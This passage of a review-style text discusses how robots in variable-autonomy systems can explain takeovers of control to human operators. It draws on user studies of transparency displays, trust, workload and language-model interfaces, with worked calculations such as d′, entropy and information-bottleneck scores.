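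Contrastive answers can also reveal behaviour that few operators would expect. Suppose the operator reverses for 30 updates and then stops to look around. By then the error has reached 0.084, and only the exception for reversing has kept her in control. Under the published rules, the software takes over almost as soon as she stops. "No progress" is a true explanation, but "You stopped reversing" explains why the takeover happened at that moment.

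Some true answers are unhelpful. An operator who learns that reversing prevents takeovers may start rolling the robot backwards whenever she wants to keep control. She would benefit more from knowing that setting the sign as her destination would have prevented this takeover. To establish that, the software would have to rerun both the three rules and the expert planner with the new destination.

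Contrastive answers work best on request because the operator has to choose the comparison. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes a suitable hybrid design, which keeps the ordinary controls on the screen and shows explanations on demand.

### Summaries of a learned switcher

A switcher that has learned its policy from data may have no readable rules. One way to explain its behavior is to run it from many starting situations and show people a selection of the results. Another is to describe its policy in natural language, as Hayes and Shah do for robots in work cited by the 2018 review.

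Suppose developers test a learned switcher in 1,000 simulated situations and find that the summary "takes over when the operator has been inactive for ten seconds, except in doorways" matches its decision in 940 of them. The summary is short enough for a briefing, and a certifier could compare it with the intended behaviour. But the other 60 situations may include the most dangerous ones, and an operator who has learnt the summary will be more surprised by the switcher's decisions in them than one who was told nothing. The summary also covers only the kinds of situation that the developers simulated.

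A summary can explain a particular takeover only if someone checks that the takeover fits the summary. If the software took over in a doorway, the sentence above would give a misleading reason.

### Robot health as a reason

A switch may also happen because the robot is performing badly. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) proposes "vitals", which measure different signs of degraded performance while the robot is running, and combines them into a single measure of health. The measures worked on a simulated robot and a real one, and the method still worked when the researchers added or removed vitals. The paper left its use in variable autonomy to future work, and Ramesh and colleagues' predictive switcher later chose levels of autonomy based on expected robot health.

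*Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) defines four vitals for a rover: forward acceleration and the rates of change of distance to the goal, heading and commanded motor voltage. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that performance has probably degraded.

A low overall health score would show the operator that something is wrong, and the separate vitals could suggest what. If the vital for distance is 0.9 and the vital for heading is 0.1, the rover may be pointing the right way with its wheels slipping. If both are high, it may be turning back and forth in front of an obstacle. "Not getting closer, turning repeatedly" is a better reason for a handover than "health 40 per cent", because the operator knows what to look for when she takes the controls.

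These are still symptoms, and like lost progress in EMICS, they can mislead. If the operator had stopped on purpose, a message giving the robot's performance as the cause would be wrong, even though the measurement was correct.

### Language models as the interface

An operator could talk to the robot instead of using a button and a fixed set of messages. *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) describes early work in which 12 people directed three simulated robots in virtual reality by speaking German. Each robot ran on its own copy of GPT-4, and another copy identified which robot the person was addressing.

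The models acted through function calls, which are structured commands from a list that the developers wrote. If someone asked for a listed object, the model could issue a "pick up" command. If the object was not listed, it was supposed to ask what the person meant.

People could change a robot's autonomy in the same conversation. In the researchers' example, a user tells a robot to do one thing at a time and ask for permission. The instruction stays in the model's record of the conversation and affects the robot's later actions. This is more flexible than a button, but the operator may forget an instruction she gave ten minutes earlier. The interface would need to display the instructions still in force to avoid a new sort of mode confusion.

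The robots' autonomy also varied when nobody had asked for a change. Jupiter, one of the robots, asked for permission to approach a key that a participant had told it to pick up. Another time, it carried three plates to the bin, one after another, in response to a single request. Lakhnati and colleagues attribute this variation to the model, which determined each time whether the robot acted or asked first.

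Participants generally found the spoken explanations helpful. One said the explanations let them compare the robots' view of the surroundings with their own. But the robots talked too much, often listing everything else they could do when they refused a request. They were also slow to reply, and some participants started speaking again before they heard the answer.

Some explanations were false. Neptune, another robot, refused to fetch a yellow key because it was behind a glass pane. When the participant had the path opened and asked again, the robot gave the same reason. It fetched the key only after the participant told it the path was clear. The system had been giving the model correct information about the room, but the model also received its own earlier answers as input, which reinforced the mistake.

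Lakhnati and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was too inconsistent to be the only controller of a real robot. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the study's findings on planning and speed are out of date. The study varied how many steps the robots planned without asking, but the robots always moved themselves, so it could not test a takeover of driving.

Language models first appeared in 2024 in the shared-control papers sampled for Hagenow and colleagues' 2026 review. Three papers that year used them, mostly to specify tasks or infer what the person wanted. In one system, by Liu and others, the robot consults a language model that has been given examples of when a person should step in. Another, called LAMS, uses a language model to change what a simple joystick controls, so that the user doesn't have to switch by hand. The same push of the stick can then have a different effect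 a moment later, so the user needs to see each change.

Other systems let people correct a robot in words while it works, and one stores such corrections so that the robot needs fewer of them later. Some robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action ask for help when the model is unsure of its next output. A common measure of this kind of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

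where p is the probability of each possible action. If a robot gives two actions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it gives both 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. High entropy doesn't always call for a takeover, since a robot that could pass a pillar equally well on either side would also score 1 bit. "Unsure what to do" would be a poor explanation there, while "left or right of the pillar?" would give the operator something to decide.

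Hagenow and colleagues say that work on these systems is not yet mature. They suggest future research on robots that communicate their uncertainty, reasoning or safety status in plain language.

### A true reason or a plausible story

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the decision, such as the rule that EMICS followed. A language model that reads the robot's log afterwards might instead write "The software took over because your connection was weak". This would be plausible in a building with poor Wi-Fi, but EMICS does not measure the connection. An operator who believed the message might move to get a better signal, and the software would still take over the next time she stopped to read.

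*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* distinguishes models that people can interpret directly from post-hoc explanations, which another method produces for a model that is hard to interpret. Someone has to check whether a post-hoc explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

A faithful explanation can also be factually wrong. When HierEMICS misreads the operator's head pose and takes over, "You are facing away from the screen" is the real reason for the switch, even though she is facing the screen. A more plausible but unfaithful explanation would hide the webcam's error from her.

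The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the stated cause, keep everything else the same and run the decision again. If the stated cause of a takeover by EMICS is a weak connection, developers can replay the recorded inputs with a strong one. EMICS would still take over, so that explanation fails the check. If they instead replay the inputs with the robot reversing, EMICS does not take over, which supports the explanation that it took over because the robot was standing still. Developers should also change factors that the explanation leaves out. If changing one of them reverses the decision, the explanation is incomplete.

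The participant who argued with Neptune about the key carried out a rough version of this test. The robot's behaviour changed after the participant corrected its stated reason, but it may have changed only because the participant insisted. A proper test would also include insisting without mentioning the glass, and would repeat each version many times because the model's answers varied.

Another check is how well an explanation predicts new decisions. This can make an explanation look better than it is, because takeovers are rare. If 1,000 recorded moments include ten takeovers, an explanation that says "the software never takes over" is right 99 per cent of the time. Developers should count correct predictions separately for the takeovers and for the moments just before them, when the software nearly acted.

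These checks need a copy of the switcher and a complete record of its inputs, and they take too long to run while the operator waits for a message. During a mission, taking the reason from the software's own log is safer. A language model could still put that reason into words or answer follow-up questions if it were limited to the logged facts. Developers would have to test whether its output included anything else.

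### Varying the detail with trust and workload

Even a faithful explanation can be too long. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that adjusts how much information a person sees from moment to moment. They tested it on a decision aid that gives advice and never takes control.

Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, some of which contained gunmen. Before entering each building, they chose light armour, which meant a three-second search, or heavy armour, which meant seven seconds. Participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. At low transparency, participants saw the robot's finding and advice. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency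 also added seven thermal images.

The controller can't observe trust or workload directly. It estimates them from whether the person follows the advice and how quickly she responds, using a model fitted to data from 196 people. It then chooses the level of transparency that it expects to give the highest total of

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

over the current and later buildings. R_T is minus the time that the person's choice of armour is likely to cost. R_W is minus her expected response time, which stands for workload. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones.

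The first term doesn't always favour trust. Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so the expected costs work out as follows.

| Robot's advice | Cost of following it | Cost of doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 s | 7 s |
| Heavy armour | 7 s | 17 s |

A person who always follows the advice therefore loses two seconds on average each time the robot recommends light armour. Suppose more detail would stop her from always following it but would raise her workload from low to high, which slows her response by about 2.3 seconds in the fitted model. With ζ at 0.5, the detail has a benefit of 1 point and a penalty of 1.13, so it isn't worth showing. With ζ at 0.95, the benefit is 1.9 and the penalty is 0.11. This calculation leaves out later buildings, but it matches the controller's behaviour. The controller never chose high transparency with ζ at 0.5. With ζ at 0.95, it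 chose high transparency when the person probably trusted the robot a great deal.

Akash and colleagues tested three settings of ζ on another 197 people. Constant high transparency produced the best decisions but slow responses. The controller's results fell between those of constant high and constant low transparency on both decision quality and response time. At a ζ of 0.91, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The controller therefore lets designers choose a compromise between decision quality and speed, but these results do not show that it removes the need for one.

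The model's estimate of trust can also change abruptly. It starts with an 87 per cent probability that trust is high, and assumes that a person with high trust rejects the advice only about 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single rejection cuts the probability of high trust to 13 per cent, before accounting for any change in trust between buildings. With a control switcher, if an operator pressed "hold" to finish reading a sign, the model would treat this as a loss of trust in the robot. The controller might then change the display to rebuild her trust unnecessarily.

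Akash and colleagues fitted the model to people who saw one level of transparency throughout a mission, so it does not account for the effect of a changing display. During a change of control, an operator may have to look for information that was on the screen a moment ago. It would be safer to keep the active level and the way to refuse a switch in a fixed place, and vary only the supporting detail.

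### Choosing what to leave out

The controller chose between three displays that people had designed by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a mathematical method to generate the explanations themselves. The method groups similar situations together and keeps only the distinctions that matter. It looks for the grouping that maximises

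I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the full description of the situation, Y is what the explanation should help a person predict, and Z is the simplified description that the person receives. I(Y;Z), which Sanneman and colleagues call informativeness, is the number of bits that Z gives about Y. I(X;Z), which they call complexity, is the number of bits about X that Z retains. A larger β penalises complexity more, which produces a simpler explanation.

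Suppose a robot has been stopped, crawling, driving normally or reversing for some time, and all four are equally likely. The software takes over only if the robot has been stopped or crawling. An explanation should help the operator predict whether the software will take over. With β at 0.25, four possible explanations score as follows.

| What the explanation distinguishes | Complexity | Informativeness | Score |
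|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Moving forwards, or not | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.25 |
| Stopped or crawling, or neither | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| All four cases | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The third explanation is the best. The second is as simple as the third but useless, because it groups a stopped robot with a reversing one. The fourth includes a distinction that does not help her predict a takeover. If β were above 1, the method would give no explanation.

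Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. In one experiment, participants saw a grid of 25 squares with different rewards, simplified into a few coloured regions. They ranked parts of the grid by importance, chose the best route across it and rated their workload. In another, the rewards depended on colours. Each experiment had usable data from 45 participants. The researchers measured lost information as distortion, the average squared error in predicting the rewards from the simplified version.

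People ranked the parts less accurately when distortion was higher, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for two kinds of grid. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.23 for the grids and 0.24 and 0.18 for the colours. Only the 0.53 correlation was statistically significant, but the link became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the data and allowed for differences between participants. Complexity in bits is therefore a rough guide to how hard an explanation will feel.

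A robot designer could set a limit on workload, find the explanation complexity that usually stays within it, and choose the most informative explanation at that level of complexity. The method needs an accurate model of what it is explaining, and the exact version becomes slow for large problems. Participants had no time limit and no robot to drive, so the acceptable complexity during a takeover is probably lower than in these experiments.

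Where the explanation appeared may have mattered too. In the grid experiment, people saw the coloured regions on the grid where they had to choose a route, and those with less distorted explanations chose better routes. In the colour experiment, people had to apply what they had learnt to a separate grid, and Sanneman and colleagues found no significant link between distortion and route quality. They suggest this extra step as one possible reason, along with lucky guesses. Operators who have to act on an explanation within seconds should probably see it on the map or camera image they already use to drive.

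## Does telling operators more make the team work better?

Sanneman and colleagues tested explanations on people who had no robot to drive. Other researchers have given people a robot or a software agent to work with and varied what it told them. In one experiment, it clearly helped to show people which goal the robot had inferred. Telling people more than that improved their decisions in some studies but not in others, and the displays people liked best were not always the ones that helped them most.

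### A robot arm that shows its guess

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a game controller to move objects with a robot arm under shared control. The software used their joystick movements and a camera on the arm to guess which object they wanted, and it blended its own command with theirs. Its share of the command grew with its confidence in the guess, so the robot's level of autonomy rose and fell during each trial.

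Everyone tried six conditions on each of two tasks.

| Condition | What the person saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Nothing, and the robot gave no help |
| Shared control, no feedback | Nothing |
| Sparse visual | A box around the object the robot had inferred |
| Rich visual | A box, name and confidence score for every candidate, coloured from red to green |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the new object whenever the guess changed |
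| Rich spoken | The name and confidence of every candidate above 40 per cent |

The guessing and the blending worked the same way in all five shared-control conditions, so any difference between these conditions came from the feedback. In the simpler task, participants put sports drinks on the top level of a shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the more complex task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a can from six objects on a cluttered table and put each in the right recycling bin.

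The main measure was alignment, the share of time the robot's guess matched the goal the task called for. All four kinds of feedback improved alignment in both tasks compared with shared control without feedback. The robot also changed its guess less often. Belsare and colleagues call these changes "corrective inputs", although they counted changes in the robot's guess, not joystick movements.

They don't report effect sizes, but anyone can calculate them from the published test statistics:

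η² = F·d₁ / (F·d₁ + d₂)

This is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the condition accounts for after removing stable differences between people. F is the test statistic, and d₁ and d₂ are its degrees of freedom, here 4 and 96.

| Measure | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | F = 8.15, η² = 0.25 | F = 20.89, η² = 0.47 |
| Changes of guess | F = 18.56, η² = 0.44 | F = 9.49, η² = 0.28 |

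Values above 0.14 conventionally count as large effects. These figures show that feedback made a consistent difference, but not how many more seconds per minute the robot spent on the right goal.

The box probably helps because a person who sees it around the wrong bottle can immediately steer firmly towards the right one. Without it, she has to work out the robot's guess from the arm's movement, which mixes the robot's command with her own.

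The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from showing the inferred goal, but a study of 25 people could easily miss a modest difference, so a single box may still be less useful than the full set of beliefs. The rich spoken version also revealed less than its name implies, because no more than two candidates can be above 40 per cent if the confidence scores add up to 100.

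Belsare and colleagues show that feedback improved coordination, which is a good reason to expect better performance, but they do not report whether it made people faster or reduced mistakes such as dropped objects. A team can agree on the goal and still be slow, for instance if the person keeps glancing at the tablet that shows the boxes.

### What people preferred

After each task, participants chose their favourite condition. Each person accounts for 4 per cent.

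| Condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 4% | 8% |
| Shared control, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |

In the simpler task, just over half of the participants preferred the rich visual display. In the cluttered task, about half preferred the sparse visual display and only four chose the rich one. One participant said the confidence scores helped them understand the robot during shelving, but they "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" during sorting.

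Belsare and colleagues conclude that a rich display becomes too much to take in when the scene is crowded. Practice could also explain the result. They randomised the order of the conditions within each task but don't mention varying the order of the tasks. If people did the shelving first, they had already used every display before sorting and may no longer have needed the numbers to understand the robot.

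Preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Hardly anyone chose rich speech, and one person found it too distracting to concentrate, yet it still improved alignment compared with no feedback. Many people switched their preference from the rich visual display to the sparse one, but the two did not differ significantly in alignment in either task.

The sparse visual display raised average trust by almost the same amount in both tasks. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.96 in the sorting task (from 4.56 to 5.52) and by 0.88 in the shelving task (from 4.40 to 5.28). Only the increase in the sorting task was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Belsare and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect of feedback on trust depends on the task, but a significant result in only one task does not show that the task mattered.

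### Five studies of planning agents

A box around a bottle shows a robot's goal but not its reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviews five studies of displays that gave more information. Each study compared three or four displays, each adding something to the one before, such as reasons, predictions or uncertainty. In four studies, people directed vehicles or soldiers with an agent's help, and in the fifth they monitored the robotic mule described earlier. None of the agents could take control from a person.

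The study by Mercado and others gives the clearest results. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended Plan A over Plan B, sometimes wrongly. The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Participants also received intelligence messages, some relevant to the choice, so they didn't have to judge the recommendation by the agent's information alone.

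| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 |

The last column combines the other two into a standard measure of how well people tell good advice from bad:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of correct advice that people accept, and F is the proportion of wrong advice that they accept, which is 0.45 with the first display. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts everything, or who accepts and rejects at random, shows no ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and has a d′ of 0. The values in the table are approximate because they come from group averages.

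The agent's reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice, which makes sense because learning that the agent hasn't allowed for fog is a reason to doubt it. The fuller displays did not significantly change workload or decision time.

The other four studies make the picture less clear.

| Study | Task | Effect of adding reasons | Effect of adding more |
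|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and others, 2016 | Accept or reject a new route for a convoy | Fewer wrong acceptances | Age of the report: the benefit disappeared |
| Wright and others, 2015 | Choose routes for soldiers that save resources | Less fuel used, in one of two experiments | Predicted resource use: part of the saving disappeared |
| Selkowitz and others, 2016 | Monitor the robotic mule | No clear change in understanding | Predictions: better understanding. Uncertainty as well: no clear benefit |
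| Stowers and others, 2016 | Choose between plans for unmanned vehicles | Not tested, since every display gave reasons | Uncertainty: most correct acceptances, but lowest usability |

In the convoy study, the middle display gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog. The fullest display added that the report of fog was an hour old. People could not tell whether the fog had cleared, and the researchers thought this ambiguity was the problem. If they were right, the problem was not the amount of information, and a display stating that the fog might have cleared could have had a different effect.

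Bhaskara concludes that too much information may overwhelm operators, but the mule study is weaker support for this than it first appears. Participants best understood the mule's reasoning and what it would do next when the display included predictions. When the researchers added uncertainty, scores no longer differed significantly from those for the simpler displays. But they also did not differ significantly from those for predictions without uncertainty, so the study does not show that uncertainty made understanding worse.

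The stacked design of the displays makes the results hard to compare, because the third display added different information in different studies: uncertainty in those by Mercado and Stowers, predictions in two others and the age of a report in the convoy study. When the results disagree, the cause could be the amount of information, the kind of information or the way the screen presented it. Bhaskara also points out that only the mule study measured situation awareness, and none tested whether people had formed a more accurate idea of how the agent worked, which is how transparency is supposed to help.

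The three studies that measured workload found that transparency had no effect on it. Two of the three that measured response time found no effect on that either. But in one experiment on guiding soldiers, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had reasons to read. Akash and colleagues also found slower responses when the display included thermal images. Fuller displays evidently don't always take longer to use, but none of the five military studies tested whether this holds under time pressure.

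### Trust and warranted trust

Trust in a robot is warranted when the robot is likely to do correctly what a person relies on it to do. Suppose the rescue robot's software takes over ten times, and eight of those takeovers are sensible. An operator who accepts all ten makes two mistakes. Another operator, who trusts the software less and refuses only the two bad takeovers, makes none. If a display led the second operator to accept every takeover, her score on a trust questionnaire would rise, but the team would perform worse.

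The convoy study contains a hint of this. The display that gave a reason but no time of report led to the fewest wrong acceptances, but it also had the lowest average trust and usability scores. The difference in trust was slight and not significant across the three displays overall, although this display scored significantly lower than the fullest one. The usability scores differed more clearly.

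Stowers and others found a similar result, but only for usability. When the screen showed uncertainty, people accepted correct advice most often but liked the interface least. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and others did not report whether either difference was significant, so this is also only tentative evidence.

In Mercado's study, by contrast, people trusted the agent's suggestions most with the fullest display, which also best helped them judge the advice. So trust and good judgement can rise together or separately, and researchers can't tell which has happened from a questionnaire alone. To find out, they have to include cases where the agent is wrong and record what people do.

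In the robot-arm study, the increase in trust was probably at least partly warranted, because the robot had the right goal more often when people could see its guess. But Belsare and colleagues did not test whether people relied on the robot more when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Explaining who decides

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes the one of these experiments that is closest to an explained change of autonomy. In the experiment, 72 people supervised a software agent as it searched a simulated burning office building. When a difficult decision came up, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured person, the agent predicted how morally sensitive the decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. The agent decided for itself if the prediction was below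 a threshold and left the decision to the person if it was above. The person could also take over a decision allocated to the agent, or hand the agent a decision allocated to them.

This is variable autonomy applied to decisions instead of driving. Each participant worked with two agents. The one with a threshold of 3.5 left 71 per cent of the decisions to people, while the one with a threshold of 5 left only 19 per cent.

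All participants saw the options, who would decide and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences took back more decisions. With the more autonomous agent, they did this more often as the sensitivity rose above about 4, while the other two groups did not. Overall, the type of explanation was only weakly associated with what people did (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

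People may have been right to make these extra overrides, even though counting them as conflicts would make the explanation look like a failure. Verhagen has a person decide once sensitivity reaches 4.2, because people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with an agent deciding above that level. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions above this threshold, participants took back only 27 per cent of them, so an explanation that prompts them to take back more could be an improvement.

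However, that benchmark reflects what people are comfortable with, not who makes the better decision. The explanations had no significant effect on the share of victims rescued. Most participants rescued everyone, so an explanation could do little to raise that share.

Verhagen also asked experts how to measure meaningful human control. Two of them argued that failing to intervene when the robot is wrong matters much more than intervening unnecessarily. That is reasonable when deciding whether to send people into a fire. But when a robot is driving down a corridor, unnecessary interventions are the conflicts for control that slow a search and annoy the operator. A display therefore can't be judged by d′ alone, because d′ doesn't reflect which mistake is worse on a given mission.

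Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the two agents, even though one left them almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other and a message accompanied each allocation. This suggests that announcing every change may not be enough to prevent mode confusion. A running total, such as "the agent has made 8 of the last 10 decisions", might have made the difference obvious.

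Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement. Participants also agreed with the less autonomous agent more often and rated it slightly higher for moral trust (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7). But the stated preference comes from fewer than a third of the participants.

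Even this experiment does not show whether explaining a switch of control is better than merely announcing it. The group with the least information still saw the predicted sensitivity, which was the reason for the allocation, so every group received some reason. None of the experiments described here compared operators who were told why a robot changed its level of autonomy with operators who were not, using the same robot and switching rule. The claim that such explanations would reduce conflicts for control is therefore based on the reasoning in earlier sections rather than on a direct test.

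Such a test would need few changes to the Birmingham experiment. Both groups would use EMICS with its alarm and spoken announcement of the new level, but only one would also hear why the software had taken over. The course would have to include both useful and mistaken takeovers, so that the researchers could see whether hearing the reason helped people tell them apart.

### Explanations that people like

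In another of Verhagen's experiments, 72 people worked with a simulated rescue robot. Depending on the person's group, the robot stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported what it was doing and why, or adjusted how much it communicated to the time pressure and to what was relevant. People generally trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that this added to their workload.

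Explanations also made people rely on the robot more, which helps only where the robot is competent. They improved situation awareness compared with silence, but only when the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell the children apart, so that the person and the robot depended heavily on each other. When the two split the work, people may have had less need to know what the robot was doing.

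*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, compared two ways for a robot to choose its explanation style in a simulated search with 46 participants. With one group, the robot used a style suited to the person's role as team leader, and with the other it picked a style at random. People in the first group trusted and understood the robot more and were more satisfied with its explanations, but the study found no such advantage in team performance or situation awareness.

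The higher satisfaction is unsurprising, because Kap chose the styles from a survey in which people ranked them. Random changes of style may also be irritating in themselves. So the study does not show that adapting explanations to a person's role is better than using one good style throughout.

### A firefighting robot that proposes where to go

Verhagen also built TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a system for a real robot. The robot proposes three destinations, the operator picks one and the robot drives there. A chart explains the proposals by comparing, for example, how long each destination would take to reach and how cluttered the path is. Four people searched a mock building made of packing boxes, using TEAMS and teleoperation separately, with up to 15 minutes for each. Waste bins stood in for victims, and a blurred camera image imitated smoke.

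| Median result | Teleoperation | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

Most of the four operators found teleoperation more frustrating than TEAMS and valued the robot's suggestions, even though they located fewer than half as many victims with TEAMS. Teleoperation was unusually awkward because each press of the joystick moved the robot one short, fixed step. Two of the four said they hardly used the explanatory chart.

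Another 26 people watched recordings of somebody using each system, and their ratings favored teleoperation instead. On average, they rated the operator's workload at 49.6 out of 100 with TEAMS and 38.6 with teleoperation, and usability at 47.0 for TEAMS and 64.6 for teleoperation. Verhagen reports that they preferred teleoperation. On the scale the dissertation describes, the published average of 1.31 would mean they preferred TEAMS, but 16 of the 26 wrote that teleoperation seemed easier and more intuitive, so the sign is probably a mistake.

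An expert who had driven firefighting robots by camera watched the same recordings and largely agreed with the people who had used the system. He thought TEAMS would reduce an operator's workload but wanted to be able to take manual control when none of the three destinations was suitable. Verhagen concludes that recordings are a poor way for non-experts to judge such systems, because steering a robot through smoke looks much easier than it is.

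TEAMS differed from teleoperation in how much the robot did as well as in what it explained, so the comparison can't show whether the chart caused the better opinions or the lower number of victims. A fairer test would compare one group using TEAMS with the chart to another using TEAMS without it.

### From simulations to trained operators

The participants in these Delft and robot-arm experiments mostly came from universities or the researchers' own contacts, and none risked anything by making a mistake. Trained operators already know much of what an explanation would teach a newcomer, so they might benefit less, but after months of practice they might also read a dense display faster. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Belsare and colleagues also leave to future work any tests with people who have motor impairments, the intended users of much assistive robotics.

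Still, the benefit of showing the inferred goal has a good chance of carrying over, because it does not depend on the operator's training or on how the software makes its guess. Only the operator knows for certain what she is trying to do, so she can recognise a wrong guess at a glance.

Operators may find it harder to correct the software's guess in the field. In the robot-arm study, the researchers had trained the software to recognise the objects in the task, and participants only had to move them. If a rescue operator's goal isn't on the software's list, steering more firmly towards it won't correct the guess. She also may not see the guess if she is busy with another task.

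The results from planning agents may not apply to changes of control. In Mercado's study, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. A control switcher may give a false reason, for example when a webcam has misread which way the operator is facing. Operators who have learnt to rely on these reasons could then accept a bad takeover more confidently than if they had seen none.

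A planning agent also waits for an answer, whereas a takeover goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is busy or undecided accepts the takeover by default. Participants who had to choose between two plans could not accept a bad one by failing to respond.

Even if people judged takeovers as well as they judged plans in Mercado's study, the effect on a team would depend on how good the switcher was. The table applies the rates for the simplest and fullest displays to 100 takeovers.

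| Takeovers that are wrong | Display | Overrides | Overrides that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | Plan only | 27 | 22 |
| 10 in 100 | Reasons and uncertainty | 18 | 10 |
| 50 in 100 | Plan only | 40 | 12 |
| 50 in 100 | Reasons and uncertainty | 46 | 6 |

With a switcher that is usually right, the better display reduces overrides from 27 to 18, mostly because people stop rejecting good takeovers. With a switcher that is wrong half the time, it increases overrides from 40 to 46 because people catch more of the bad takeovers. Operators judge better in both cases, but a researcher who counted only overrides would conclude that the display helped with the first switcher and did harm with the second.
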